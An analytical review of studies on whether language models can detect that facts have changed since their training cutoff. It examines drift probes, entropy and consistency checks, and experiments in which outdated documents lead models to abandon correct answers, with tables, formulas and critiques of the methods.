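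Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, come closer to the problem by including 750 questions about events after the models' cutoffs. The other 2,250 questions concern invented things, very obscure facts and details missing from a document. The researchers gave all 3,000 questions to 14 models without search, then asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini declined or hedged on 28% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 86%. These figures come from automatic labels, which undercounted declining and hedging by about 14 percentage points in a hand-checked sample.

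How often a model held back did not reliably indicate how well its confidence matched its accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67. With only 14 models, the true relationship could be anything from weakly negative to fairly strongly positive.

The confidence numbers were also hard to interpret. Models were supposed to report a confidence of 0 when they declined to answer, but they did so in only 7% to 80% of refusals, depending on the model. Some other refusals came with values such as 0.95, probably meaning that the model was sure about declining. Şenol and colleagues did not ask matching questions about events before the cutoff, so a model that declined may have been cautious about everything.

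### Probabilities and repeated answers

A model's probabilities might show uncertainty that its answers don't state. Pletenev and colleagues tested this with 200 "evergreen" questions, whose answers stay the same, and 200 mutable ones. They measured perplexity and entropy for 11 models. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Both measures were higher for mutable questions, but the correlations were mild, at 0.20 to 0.34 for perplexity and 0.17 to 0.35 for entropy.

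Correlations of 0.17 and 0.35 would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.60 and 0.70 if the scores in each group followed normal distributions with equal variance. Perplexity scores are skewed, so the conversion is rough, but it suggests that uncertainty identifies changeable facts somewhat better than guessing.

Asking the models directly worked better. Given ten examples, most could classify questions by whether their answers change over time. Pletenev and colleagues scored the results with a weighted F1, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, compared with 0.637 for random answers. Two of the 12 models did worse than random. F1 and correlation are different measures, so we can't say exactly how much better asking worked.

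Mutability also predicted GPT-4o's decisions to search the web. Those decisions had correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 with mutability as measured by human labels and by a small text classifier. No measure of uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36. A search system could therefore get much of the benefit from the question's text, without using the model's probabilities.

These findings do not show that a model's uncertainty indicates whether a fact *has* changed. Fierro and colleagues found that models are less confident about changeable facts, but this applies to a team whose coach stayed as much as to one whose coach left. A coach's departure after training changes neither the model's probabilities nor its activations.

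The same problem affects consistency checks, which ask a question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance that two independent answers agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose a model is asked who was Pennsylvania's governor in 2018 and who was governor in 2024, and both times it gives "Tom Wolf" a probability of 95% and one other name 5%. For comparison, suppose it has no real information about some minor official and spreads its probability evenly over twenty names.

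| Kind of answer | Probabilities | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (2018) | 95% and 5% | 0.905 |
| Stale (2024) | 95% and 5% | 0.905 |
| Confabulated | 5% for each of 20 names | 0.05 |

The check easily detects the confabulated answer but can't distinguish the stale answer from the correct one. Taking more samples or measuring entropy doesn't help, because both rely on the same probabilities.

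Asking a question repeatedly is more useful when a model has learned both the old answer and the new one. Phan and Nguyen asked four models about the same 80 addresses three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gave the new province alone about half the time on plain questions, gave the same type of answer all three times for only 56% of addresses, so disagreement between its answers could serve as a warning. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Muse-Glimmer, the figure was 80% to 100%. However, those two models ran at a setting that always picks the most likely next word, which makes repeated answers more alike, so this is not a proper test of consistency checks.

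Standard benchmarks can hide the weakness of these checks. Pletenev and colleagues found that up to 18% of the questions in popular datasets have answers that can change, and many of the reference answers are old. TriviaQA, released in 2017, still lists Dominic Grieve as the current Attorney General for England and Wales. If a model gives that name every time, the benchmark counts the answer as correct and the consistency check as successful.

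### Missing information or unexpressed information

If some prompt gets a model to give the new answer more often than guessing would, the model has the information. If researchers find no such prompt, the information may be missing, or they may not have tried the right prompt.

Claude Haiku 5.5's answers about the Vietnamese addresses depended heavily on the prompt. With reasoning off, it gave the new province for about 1% of plain questions, 20% of questions that included a date and 78% of questions that named the reorganization. With reasoning on, it gave the new province for 94% of questions that included only a date. A study that used only plain questions, or only dated questions with reasoning off, would have concluded that the model lacked knowledge of the reform. Some of the models that Phan and Nguyen classed as lacking it could have that knowledge too.

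A model's knowledge of a change can also be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct successor for each of the 29 provinces that had been merged into a province with a different name. But it correctly named the new ward that had replaced an old one only 65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reorganization.

Training data usually contains no record of a change after the cutoff, so a model could at most predict that its old answer is probably out of date. Users might never see that prediction, because common grading methods give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which encourages models to guess, as Şenol and colleagues note. Asking "Is this answer likely to be out of date?" would test whether the model can express the prediction. If it answers no, the prediction could still be present in its activations.

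## Probes trained to recognise changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues looked for such a prediction by training drift probes on six models. The revised abstract of their study reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 for the probes, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for methods that look for errors or uncertainty. The first version, which appeared in May 2026 as *The Geometry of Forgetting*, gave slightly higher figures of 0.83 to 0.95 for the probes and 0.49 to 0.57 for the other methods.

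The revised version also makes a more modest claim. The first abstract describes drift as "whether a stored fact has changed since training", and its title calls drift an "independent axis". The revised version drops that phrase from the title and refers to knowledge that is "likely out-of-date".

### The questions and the models

The first version's dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each concerning who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Elbadry and colleagues chose these four kinds of fact because the answers change often and Wikidata usually gives the exact day. For each fact, they took the full list of past and present holders from a copy of Wikidata saved on April 27, 2026. The questions cover 2010 to 2026, with more about recent years, and leave out years in which the answer changed partway through.

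The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters. Elbadry and colleagues date the models' training cutoffs from September 2022 for Llama-2-7B to June 2024 for Qwen-2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma-2. Some of these dates are uncertain. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) notes that the official description of Qwen2.5 gives no exact cutoff. Mistral released Mistral-7B in September 2023, the month assigned as its cutoff, so its training data probably ended earlier and some of its drift labels may be wrong.

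### Two definitions of drift

The main text and the appendix of the first version define drift differently. The main text compares the holder at the model's cutoff, $\tau$, with the holder on the day of the Wikidata copy, $t_{\text{now}}$:

$$\text{drifted} \iff \text{holder at } \tau \neq \text{holder at } t_{\text{now}}$$

The year in the question plays no part in this definition. In the appendix, which describes the labelling procedure, a question counts as drifted if the correct holder *for the year in the question* took office after the cutoff. The two rules disagree about Pennsylvania in 2018. For Llama-2, with its cutoff of September 2022, they give:

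| Question | Correct answer | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2018? | Tom Wolf, from 2015 | Drifted | Not drifted |
| Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Josh Shapiro, from 2023 | Drifted | Drifted |

The rules in the main text and the appendix can also disagree about years after the cutoff. If a club changed its coach in 2025, a question about 2024 counts as drifted under the main text's rule but not under the appendix's, because the club still had its pre-cutoff coach in 2024.

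The published results probably use the labelling rule in the appendix. Elbadry and colleagues report that drifted questions cluster in late years. The main text's rule would give every question about a fact the same label whatever its year, so there would be no reason to expect that clustering. The probe's task is therefore to predict whether the right answer for a given year is someone who arrived after the cutoff.

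### Five types of answer

A program compared each model's answer with the list of holders and sorted it into one of five main types. The table below applies the appendix's rules to Llama-2's answers about Pennsylvania. The Wolf example for 2024 comes from the study, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Year in the question | Model's answer | Type | Drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tom Wolf | Stable-correct | No |
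| 2018 | Tom Corbett | Anachronism | No |
| 2024 | Tom Wolf | Obsolete-current: in office at the cutoff, since replaced | Yes |
| 2024 | Tom Corbett | Stale-recall: left office before the cutoff | Yes |
| 2024 | Someone who never held the office | Confabulation | Yes |

Both "obsolete-current" and "stale-recall" answers are stale because they were once true, but a stale-recall answer was already out of date when training ended. For example, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left the club before the model's cutoff. More recent training data wouldn't necessarily fix this kind of error, because the model didn't give the latest name it could have learned from the data it already had.

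Elbadry and colleagues also trained the probes on a sixth group, the other wrong answers to questions that had not drifted, but did not analyse it separately. They set aside refusals and garbled text. Their tables have no row for correct answers to drifted questions, which a model might give if its training data ran past the stated cutoff.

### How the probes work

Elbadry and colleagues took a vector for each question from the residual stream at the first token of the model's answer. For Llama-2 they used the second token, because the first is only a space. The vector can therefore reflect both the question and the name the model has started to give.

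The reported results come from the best of the linear probes trained at each layer. Training penalised large weights, which pushes many to zero and makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training questions. The test set contained a fifth of the facts and all the questions about them. The 1,342 facts cover 1,334 governments, teams and other subjects, so the probe had almost never seen the subject of a test question during training.

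However, all four kinds of fact appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe could learn from some clubs that coaches change often and apply this to others. Fierro and colleagues avoided this in their mutability study by testing on kinds of fact that were absent from training. A similar test of the drift probes, such as training on coaches and owners and testing on heads of government, would show whether they depend on how often each kind of fact changes.

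### The calendar problem

A question about who held an office in 2014 can't have drifted for a model whose training data ends in 2022, because that person took office before the cutoff. All the drifted questions are about later years, so a probe can do well just by detecting the year in the question.

Suppose 80% of the undrifted questions are about years before the cutoff (an invented figure). A rule that flags every later year would rank each drifted question above all of those and tie with the remaining 20%. Its AUROC would be

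$$0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 = 0.9$$

without any information about who held which office.

Elbadry and colleagues dealt with this by training and testing the probes only on questions about years after the cutoff year. The table shows the results with and without this restriction.

| Model | Cutoff | Years left | AUROC, all years | AUROC, restricted | 95% interval, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
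| Llama-2-7B | Sep 2022 | 2023–2026 | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.927–0.971 |
| Mistral-7B | Sep 2023 | 2024–2026 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.895–0.955 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | 2024–2026 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.901–0.962 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jun 2024 | 2025–2026 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.783–0.918 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jun 2024 | 2025–2026 | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.739–0.888 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jun 2024 | 2025–2026 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.780–0.905 |

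The AUROC fell by 0.07 on average, which Elbadry and colleagues call an upper bound on how much the year contributed. They say the restriction eliminates the problem, but it only removes the years in which no question could have drifted. Among the remaining years, later ones still allow more time for a fact to change. Llama-2's data was less than four months old at the start of 2023 and more than three years old by 2026. A probe that gives higher scores to later years would still do better than chance.

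The restricted scores are consistent with this. AUROC is highest for Llama-2, which has four years left, lower for the two models with three years, and lowest for the three models with two. The amount of training data could also explain the pattern, because Llama-2 has 1,219 drifted questions, while Qwen-2.5 and the Gemma models have about 260 each. Scoring the questions for each year separately would help decide between these explanations, since the year can't help a probe rank two questions about 2025.

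Elbadry and colleagues also plotted the probe's score against the year in which each fact last changed. Scores were strongly negative for facts that changed well before the cutoff and rose above zero only near it. The curve shows that the probe reproduces its labels well. But those labels switch from "no" to "yes" at the cutoff, so any accurate probe would produce a similar curve, whatever information it used.

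### The choice of layer

Choosing the best of 27 to 43 layers can inflate a score, because one layer may do well by luck. In every model, the top five layers had AUROCs within 0.007 of each other, so the choice among them made little difference. However, neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the same test questions could inflate all their scores.

For five of the six models, the best layer changed after the restriction to later years. The appendix of Elbadry and colleagues' paper also gives more cautious AUROCs for the later years, using the layer that was best for all years. These range from 0.78 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.93 for Mistral. The signal therefore doesn't depend on picking one particular layer, although the three models with the latest cutoffs all score close to 0.8 or below on this estimate.

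The best layer varies widely between models. It is layer 29 of 32 in Llama-3.1 but layer 6 of 32 in Mistral. At such an early layer, a model has had little chance to look up who holds an office, so Mistral's probe may rely mainly on the question. The evidence for this is weak, because probes on later layers of Mistral might do almost as well.

### Why the other methods score near chance

The first version compares the drift probes with eleven other methods. Several use the model's output probabilities, such as the entropy of its next token. Semantic entropy, which averaged 0.54 across the six models, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Three more methods read activations:

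- **Semantic entropy probes** predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, without sampling. They had the highest average, 0.57.
- **SAPLMA** is a small neural network that predicts from activations whether a statement is true. It averaged 0.53.
- **CCS** searches without labels for a direction that gives opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. It averaged 0.54.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained SAPLMA's network on drift labels instead of truth labels. Its average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.82, not far below the linear probes' 0.89. Most of the drift probes' advantage therefore comes from their training labels. Methods designed to find errors do badly here because the task is to find changed facts.

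The two tasks are especially different in this dataset because the models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong. The next table gives percentages calculated from the counts in the first version, excluding the answers that Elbadry and colleagues set aside. The last column shows the AUROC of an ideal correctness detector, which perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones but uses no other information.

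| Model | Drifted questions | Once-true answers to them | Undrifted questions answered correctly | AUROC of an ideal correctness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,219 | 355 (29%) | 14% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 499 | 104 (21%) | 16% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 489 | 157 (32%) | 18% | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 263 | 37 (14%) | 8% | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 127 (48%) | 24% | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 257 | 70 (27%) | 12% | 0.56 |

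To see where the last column comes from, take Llama-2. All the drifted questions in these counts have wrong answers. The ideal detector ranks a drifted question above the 14% of undrifted ones that Llama-2 answered correctly, and ties with the 86% that it answered wrongly:

$$0.14 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.86 = 0.57$$

So even a detector that identified every wrong answer perfectly would reach an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62. The comparison is approximate, because the counts cover all years, while Elbadry and colleagues scored the methods only on later ones. A real detector could also score higher by ranking some wrong answers above others, as semantic entropy probes may have done on Gemma-2-2B, where they reached 0.75. Still, the low scores reflect the mix of questions more than the methods' ability to catch stale answers.

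Elbadry and colleagues explain the low scores differently. They argue that a model represents drift along a direction separate from correctness and uncertainty, so methods based on those two cannot detect it. Their geometric tests of this claim are separate evidence. The near-chance scores give the claim little further support, because this mix of answers would produce low scores even if the claim were false.

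### What the probes are detecting

For every model in the table, only a minority of the drifted questions are cases like Wolf, where the model gives a name that used to be right. These are the cases that matter to a user worried about outdated answers, so the probes' scores may not show how well they detect what that user cares about.

In the other cases, the model named someone who was not on the list of holders. When asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2 said Bilić, but the correct answer was Jelavić. Llama-2 may never have learned the name of any Lokomotiva coach. If so, it had no stored fact to go out of date, but the drift label is still "yes" because the club changed its coach.

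A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one, so some of these cases may involve old facts that the model failed to retrieve. But a probe that gives many such questions high scores is probably relying on the year or the type of fact. Separate AUROCs for once-true and invented answers would show how much each contributes to the overall score.

### How uncertain the stale answers are

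Elbadry and colleagues say that a model is confident when it gives a stale answer because it is recalling a fact. Their entropy figures support this only in part, since stale answers fall about halfway between correct and confabulated ones. Across the six models, mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for confabulated answers.

An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, with the share missed ranging from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5. On average, 31% of all stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. This share would be about 50% if models were as certain of stale answers as of correct ones, so entropy provides some warning of stale answers, but only a weak one.

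In the Tom Wolf example, by contrast, the correct answer for 2018 and the stale answer for 2024 had identical probabilities. One reason may be that stale-recall answers exclude people who were still in office at the cutoff, as Wolf was. Llama-2 named Tuchel even though another coach had replaced him before the cutoff, and its training data may have contained several competing names. The first version gives no entropy figure for obsolete-current answers, which would better test for confidently outdated knowledge.

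The figures also conflict with another explanation in the appendix, that stale answers are "perfectly self-consistent" when a model answers the same question repeatedly. An entropy of 1.99 is equivalent to an even choice among about four options if measured in bits, or about seven if measured in nats. A model with that much uncertainty about its next word would often vary its answer.

### Telling stale answers from invented ones

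Elbadry and colleagues trained another probe on drifted questions only, to distinguish stale-recall answers from confabulations. Its AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen-2.5 and between 0.94 and 0.995 for the other five models, with an average of 0.96. The Qwen-2.5 figure is much less certain than the rest, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.98, because that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers.

This result could be useful in practice because an answer that was once true needs updating, while an invented one means that the model probably never knew. Elbadry and colleagues report average entropies of 1.99 and 2.93 for the two types, which suggests that they can be at least partly distinguished from a model's output, although the paper describes them as indistinguishable that way. It would help to know how well entropy alone separates them.

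The probe may also be detecting how familiar the subject is. Text about Paris Saint-Germain is plentiful and names its past coaches many times, while text about NK Lokomotiva is scarce. A model is therefore likely to produce a real name for the famous club and a made-up one for the obscure club. A probe that detected only a club's fame would then separate the two types fairly well, without any information about whether an answer was out of date.

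### The test on past holders

A drift probe might work by detecting that the model has named a former office-holder. To check this, Elbadry and colleagues compared stale-recall answers with anachronisms. In both, the model names someone who left office before the cutoff, but only the stale-recall questions have drifted. The figures are average probe scores before the sigmoid function, so positive means "drifted" and negative means "not drifted".

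| Model | Correct | Anachronism | Stale-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −6.28 | −5.66 | +4.09 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.88 | −2.35 | +2.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.36 | −2.61 | +2.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.77 | −3.21 | +0.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −3.22 | −2.14 | +2.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.09 | −2.79 | +2.18 |

Anachronisms score much closer to correct answers than to stale-recall answers in every model, so the probe is not simply detecting the names of former holders.

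The test doesn't rule out that the probe is predicting from the kind of fact and the year, because stale-recall answers may be more common for fast-changing facts and late years. The test would be stronger if it compared the two types of answer within one kind of fact and one year.

### The missing text-only comparison

The simplest check on all these results would be a classifier given only the kind of fact, the year and the text of the question, but the first version doesn't report one. This check matters because a detector that used only the kind of fact and the year reached an AUROC of 0.86 in the earlier example with invented rates of change.

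Text can support fairly specific forecasts of how long a fact will stay true. Zhang and Choi trained their duration model on news text and on databases of dated facts. In their example, the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens stays true for four years. A text classifier trained on Elbadry and colleagues' questions could learn similar patterns, such as which sports teams replace their coaches most often.

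This comparison would take little compute, because it needs only the questions and their labels, not the language models. According to the first version of the paper, the data and code will be made public. If a text classifier scored only about 0.7 on the later years, the drift probes would be detecting something that isn't easy to find in the question's wording. Elbadry and colleagues instead compare models with different cutoffs on identical questions, which tests whether the scores depend on the model.

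### A smaller probe with a text-only baseline

Ahmed and colleagues did include a text-only baseline, for a probe with a different target. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned its *Chevron* decision, which had required courts to defer to federal agencies' interpretations of the law for four decades.

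Every item in this collection has changed, so it can't be used to train a probe to distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones. Ahmed and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would give the current or the outdated answer without documents to consult. They read the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The baseline was a classifier that used the words and two-word phrases in the text.

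| Model and subject | Questions | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 75 | 0.631 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, software | 17 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, platform policy | 12 | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, law | 36 | 0.316 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 81 | 0.674 | 0.549 |

The probe beat the text classifier in every field except law, where it did worse than guessing. The samples are small. With 75 questions, the margin of error is roughly 0.14, so Qwen2.5's medical score could be due to chance, and the policy result is based on only 12 questions. Several of the text classifier's scores are below 0.5, which can happen when researchers train and test on different parts of a very small dataset. These low scores make the probe's lead look larger.

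The medical results are the most convincing because they are in the same direction in two models. They suggest that activations contain some information about whether a model will output the old advice or the new. But this signal is weaker than the one Elbadry and colleagues report, and it concerns what the model has learned to output, not whether a fact changed after its cutoff.

### Outdated documents

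When a drift probe flags an answer as possibly outdated, a system can search for a newer one. Elbadry and colleagues write that searching only in these cases gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but the section they cite for this contains no search experiment. The benefit would also depend on what the search finds.

In their main experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took medical questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and gave it one outdated document. Llama-3.1-8B then got 30% of them wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave up its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions. When given matching up-to-date documents, models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong, so they use documents readily but often fail to reject outdated ones.

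The researchers used the logit lens to see where in the network an outdated document takes effect. This technique converts a middle layer's vector into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They measured how strongly each layer favoured the current answer over the outdated one, with and without the document. In Qwen2.5-7B, the document lowered this preference by an average of 0.008 in the first half of the layers and 1.380 in the second half. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average reductions were 0.169 and 1.897.

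A clear internal effect like this can still be a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly. Ahmed and colleagues varied how firmly the prompt told the model to follow the document. Between the weakest and strongest instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 30% to 66%, but the average shift in its later layers rose only from 1.815 to 1.848. A larger shift on a given question did not make a wrong answer noticeably more likely in either model.

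The models' own judgments were no more reliable. In separate prompts, Ahmed and colleagues gave the dates and asked whether a recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B chose "uncertain" for 76 of 87 outdated recommendations and "superseded" for only one. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Even after labelling a recommendation superseded in one prompt, Llama-3.1-8B often followed it in another. It gave wrong answers to 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly on its own.

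Larger models did much better when the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying. In a test with 50 reversals, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B were given the same old document with a date before the change and a date after it. With only the dates, they switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 cases, respectively. When a sentence also gave the end date of the old advice, they switched in 50 and 47. The models could compare two dates, but they rarely inferred that the document was out of date.

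## Whether the signal is separate from correctness and uncertainty

Models tend to answer questions about changed facts incorrectly, so a drift probe could work by detecting that an answer is wrong or that the model is unsure of it. In their revised abstract, Elbadry and colleagues report that the drift probe's direction is almost perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty, and conclude that models encode drift separately from both.

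The first version supports this with five tests. Each compares the drift probe with two other linear probes, one for whether the model's answer is correct and one for how uncertain the model is. Before training the uncertainty probe, the researchers removed the part of its labels that correctness could predict.

### What "encoded separately" could mean

Two signals can be separate in at least four ways:

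| What is different | How to check |
|---|---|
| The labels | Count how often drifted questions get wrong answers and undrifted ones get right answers |
| The directions | Measure the angle between the probes' weights |
| The information | See whether activations predict drift among answers that are equally wrong and equally uncertain |
| The use | Change one signal inside the model and see whether the output changes differently than for the other |

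Whether the correctness and drift labels differ depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose a model knew every office-holder up to its cutoff and always named the latest one it knew. On questions about later years, it would be wrong exactly when the answer had changed, so a perfect correctness probe would also be a perfect drift probe. In Elbadry and colleagues' data, the two labels differ because the models also got most of the unchanged facts wrong.

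Whether correctness and uncertainty go together in a model can depend on the questions used to test it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. On three standard sets of questions, this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as well as a classifier that used the model's activations. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.48, while the activation classifier still reached 0.93.

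### The angle between the probes' weights

The first test measures the cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors. For drift and correctness, this is

$$\cos(w_d, w_c) = \frac{w_d \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_d \rVert \, \lVert w_c \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The largest cosine between the drift probe and either of the other two probes was 0.136 in any model, an angle of about 82 degrees.

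This sounds like a striking result, but in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. To see why, take two random vectors of length 1 in Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions, and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096, and the typical size of the cosine is

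$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

About 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, so we should expect a small cosine even from probes that have learned nothing. The cosine for drift and correctness in Llama-2 is 0.136, almost nine times the typical random value, which suggests a slight overlap. However, an appendix table gives 0.01 for the same pair, which would suggest none.

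The way Elbadry and colleagues trained their probes also pushes cosines towards zero. Their penalty on large weights sets many weights to exactly zero, and two probes that share no coordinates are perpendicular whatever those coordinates represent. If each probe kept 100 of the 4,096 weights, chosen at random, they would share only two or three on average (100 × 100 / 4,096 ≈ 2.4). Noise has a similar effect because, with fewer questions than dimensions, part of each weight vector reflects chance patterns in the training set that differ from label to label.

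Even two probes for the same property can be nearly perpendicular. Cho and colleagues trained one correctness probe on TruthfulQA and another on HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and accurate answers. The cosine between them was 0.08 in absolute value. Both probes had learned to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, although the TruthfulQA probe did worse than chance on HaluEval. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that two probes detect different concepts.

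It would help to train two drift probes on separate halves of the facts and measure the cosine between them. If that cosine were also close to 0.1, the near-zero cosine between drift and correctness would be very little evidence that the two signals are separate.

### Correlation between the scores

The second test uses the probes' scores instead of their weights. If $s_d$ and $s_c$ are the drift and correctness scores for the same question, their correlation is

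$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(s_d, s_c)}{\sigma_d \, \sigma_c}$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the scores. The drift score's correlation with either of the other scores was at most 0.20 in absolute value. Since $0.20^2 = 0.04$, one score accounts for at most 4% of the variance in the other.

This is better evidence than the angle, because correlated scores would reveal an overlap even between perpendicular probes. But the labels themselves already limit how strong the correlation can be. Llama-2's 1,219 drifted questions all had wrong answers in the published counts, as did 1,741 of its 2,020 undrifted ones. Two perfect probes, whose scores simply equalled the labels, would then have a correlation of

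$$r = -\frac{1219 \times 279}{\sqrt{1219 \times 2020 \times 279 \times 2960}} \approx -0.24$$

For the other five models, the same calculation gives −0.08 to −0.18. The comparison is rough because these counts cover all years, while Elbadry and colleagues measured the correlations only on questions about years after the cutoff. Still, even perfect probes would produce correlations of about the measured size, up to 0.20, on this mix of questions. The measured correlations rule out the possibility that the drift probe mostly detects correctness, but they don't show that the two signals are unrelated inside the model.

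Another result suggests that the drift and correctness signals are related. In Mistral, the correctness probe's scores separated drifted questions from undrifted ones with an AUROC of 0.71. Knowing exactly which answers were right would give an AUROC of only about 0.58 on the same questions, so the probe probably also responds to something else that correlates with drift, such as an unfamiliar subject or a late year. The probe's score of 0.71 is hard to reconcile with Elbadry and colleagues' conclusion that methods based on correctness or uncertainty should be "structurally unable" to detect drift.

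### Removing directions from the activations

The third and fourth tests delete the other signals and check whether a drift probe still works. In the third, the researchers put the correctness and uncertainty weights side by side in a matrix $W = [w_c, w_u]$ and remove the part of each activation vector that lies along them:

$$h' = h - W(W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top h$$

They then trained a new drift probe on the vectors $h'$. Its AUROC differed from the original probe's by at most about 0.001 in any model. Removing two random directions instead changed the AUROC by up to 0.0006 (the 95th percentile of 100 repetitions).

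This test adds little to the first, because nearly perpendicular weights almost guarantee the result. Suppose the researchers remove only $w_c$, scaled to length 1. The original drift probe's score on the new vector is

$$w_d \cdot h' = w_d \cdot h - (w_c \cdot h)(w_d \cdot w_c)$$

If the two sets of weights are perpendicular, $w_d \cdot w_c = 0$ and the removal doesn't change the score. The old drift probe would then work just as well as before, so a retrained one should too.

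The fourth test, iterative null-space projection (INLP), goes further. It trains a correctness probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another correctness probe on what remains, and repeats this until it has removed ten directions:

$$h^{(i+1)} = h^{(i)} - \frac{w_i \cdot h^{(i)}}{w_i \cdot w_i} \, w_i$$

After this, the drift probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.012. Removing ten uncertainty directions instead changed it by at most 0.007. These changes are small, but some are well above the 95th percentile for removing ten random directions, which was 0.001 or 0.002. The two largest, in Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, were about ten times that value. Elbadry and colleagues attribute these two to the drift and correctness probes being at adjacent layers in those models, not to shared information.

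Ten directions are about 0.24% of Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions, so a signal that is also encoded elsewhere would survive their removal. Interpreting the result requires a positive control, which checks that the procedure can destroy a signal it targets. The obvious control is to remove ten correctness directions and test whether correctness is still predictable. The first version reports the effect of removing random directions but not this control.

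Cho and colleagues ran a similar check on correctness, and INLP did poorly. They compared it with RLACE, a method that searches for the projection that leaves a linear classifier with as little information as possible. The table gives the AUROC of correctness detection on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Before removal | After 32 rounds of INLP | After RLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
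| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

A good part of the correctness signal remained after 32 rounds, more than three times as many as Elbadry and colleagues used. The drift probes may therefore still have had plenty of correctness information to use after the fourth test. Repeating the test with RLACE, which did reduce correctness detection to guessing, would settle this.

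Elbadry and colleagues' results also show that the test is insensitive. When they applied INLP to correctness and uncertainty, which they regard as related, the AUROC changed by at most 0.020. The change of 0.012 for drift and correctness is therefore weak evidence that those two are unrelated.

### Differences between class means

The fifth test needs no trained probe. For each label, it takes the average activation vector of the questions with that label and subtracts the average of the questions without it:

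$$\delta = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{label is yes}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{label is no})$$

Elbadry and colleagues included this test to rule out their method of training the probes as the cause of the near-zero cosines. The table shows the cosines between these differences in means, followed by the cosines between the probes' weights from the same appendix.

| Model | Means: drift and correctness | Means: drift and uncertainty | Means: correctness and uncertainty | Weights: drift and correctness | Weights: drift and uncertainty | Weights: correctness and uncertainty |
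|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.27 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.39 | 0.35 | −0.92 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
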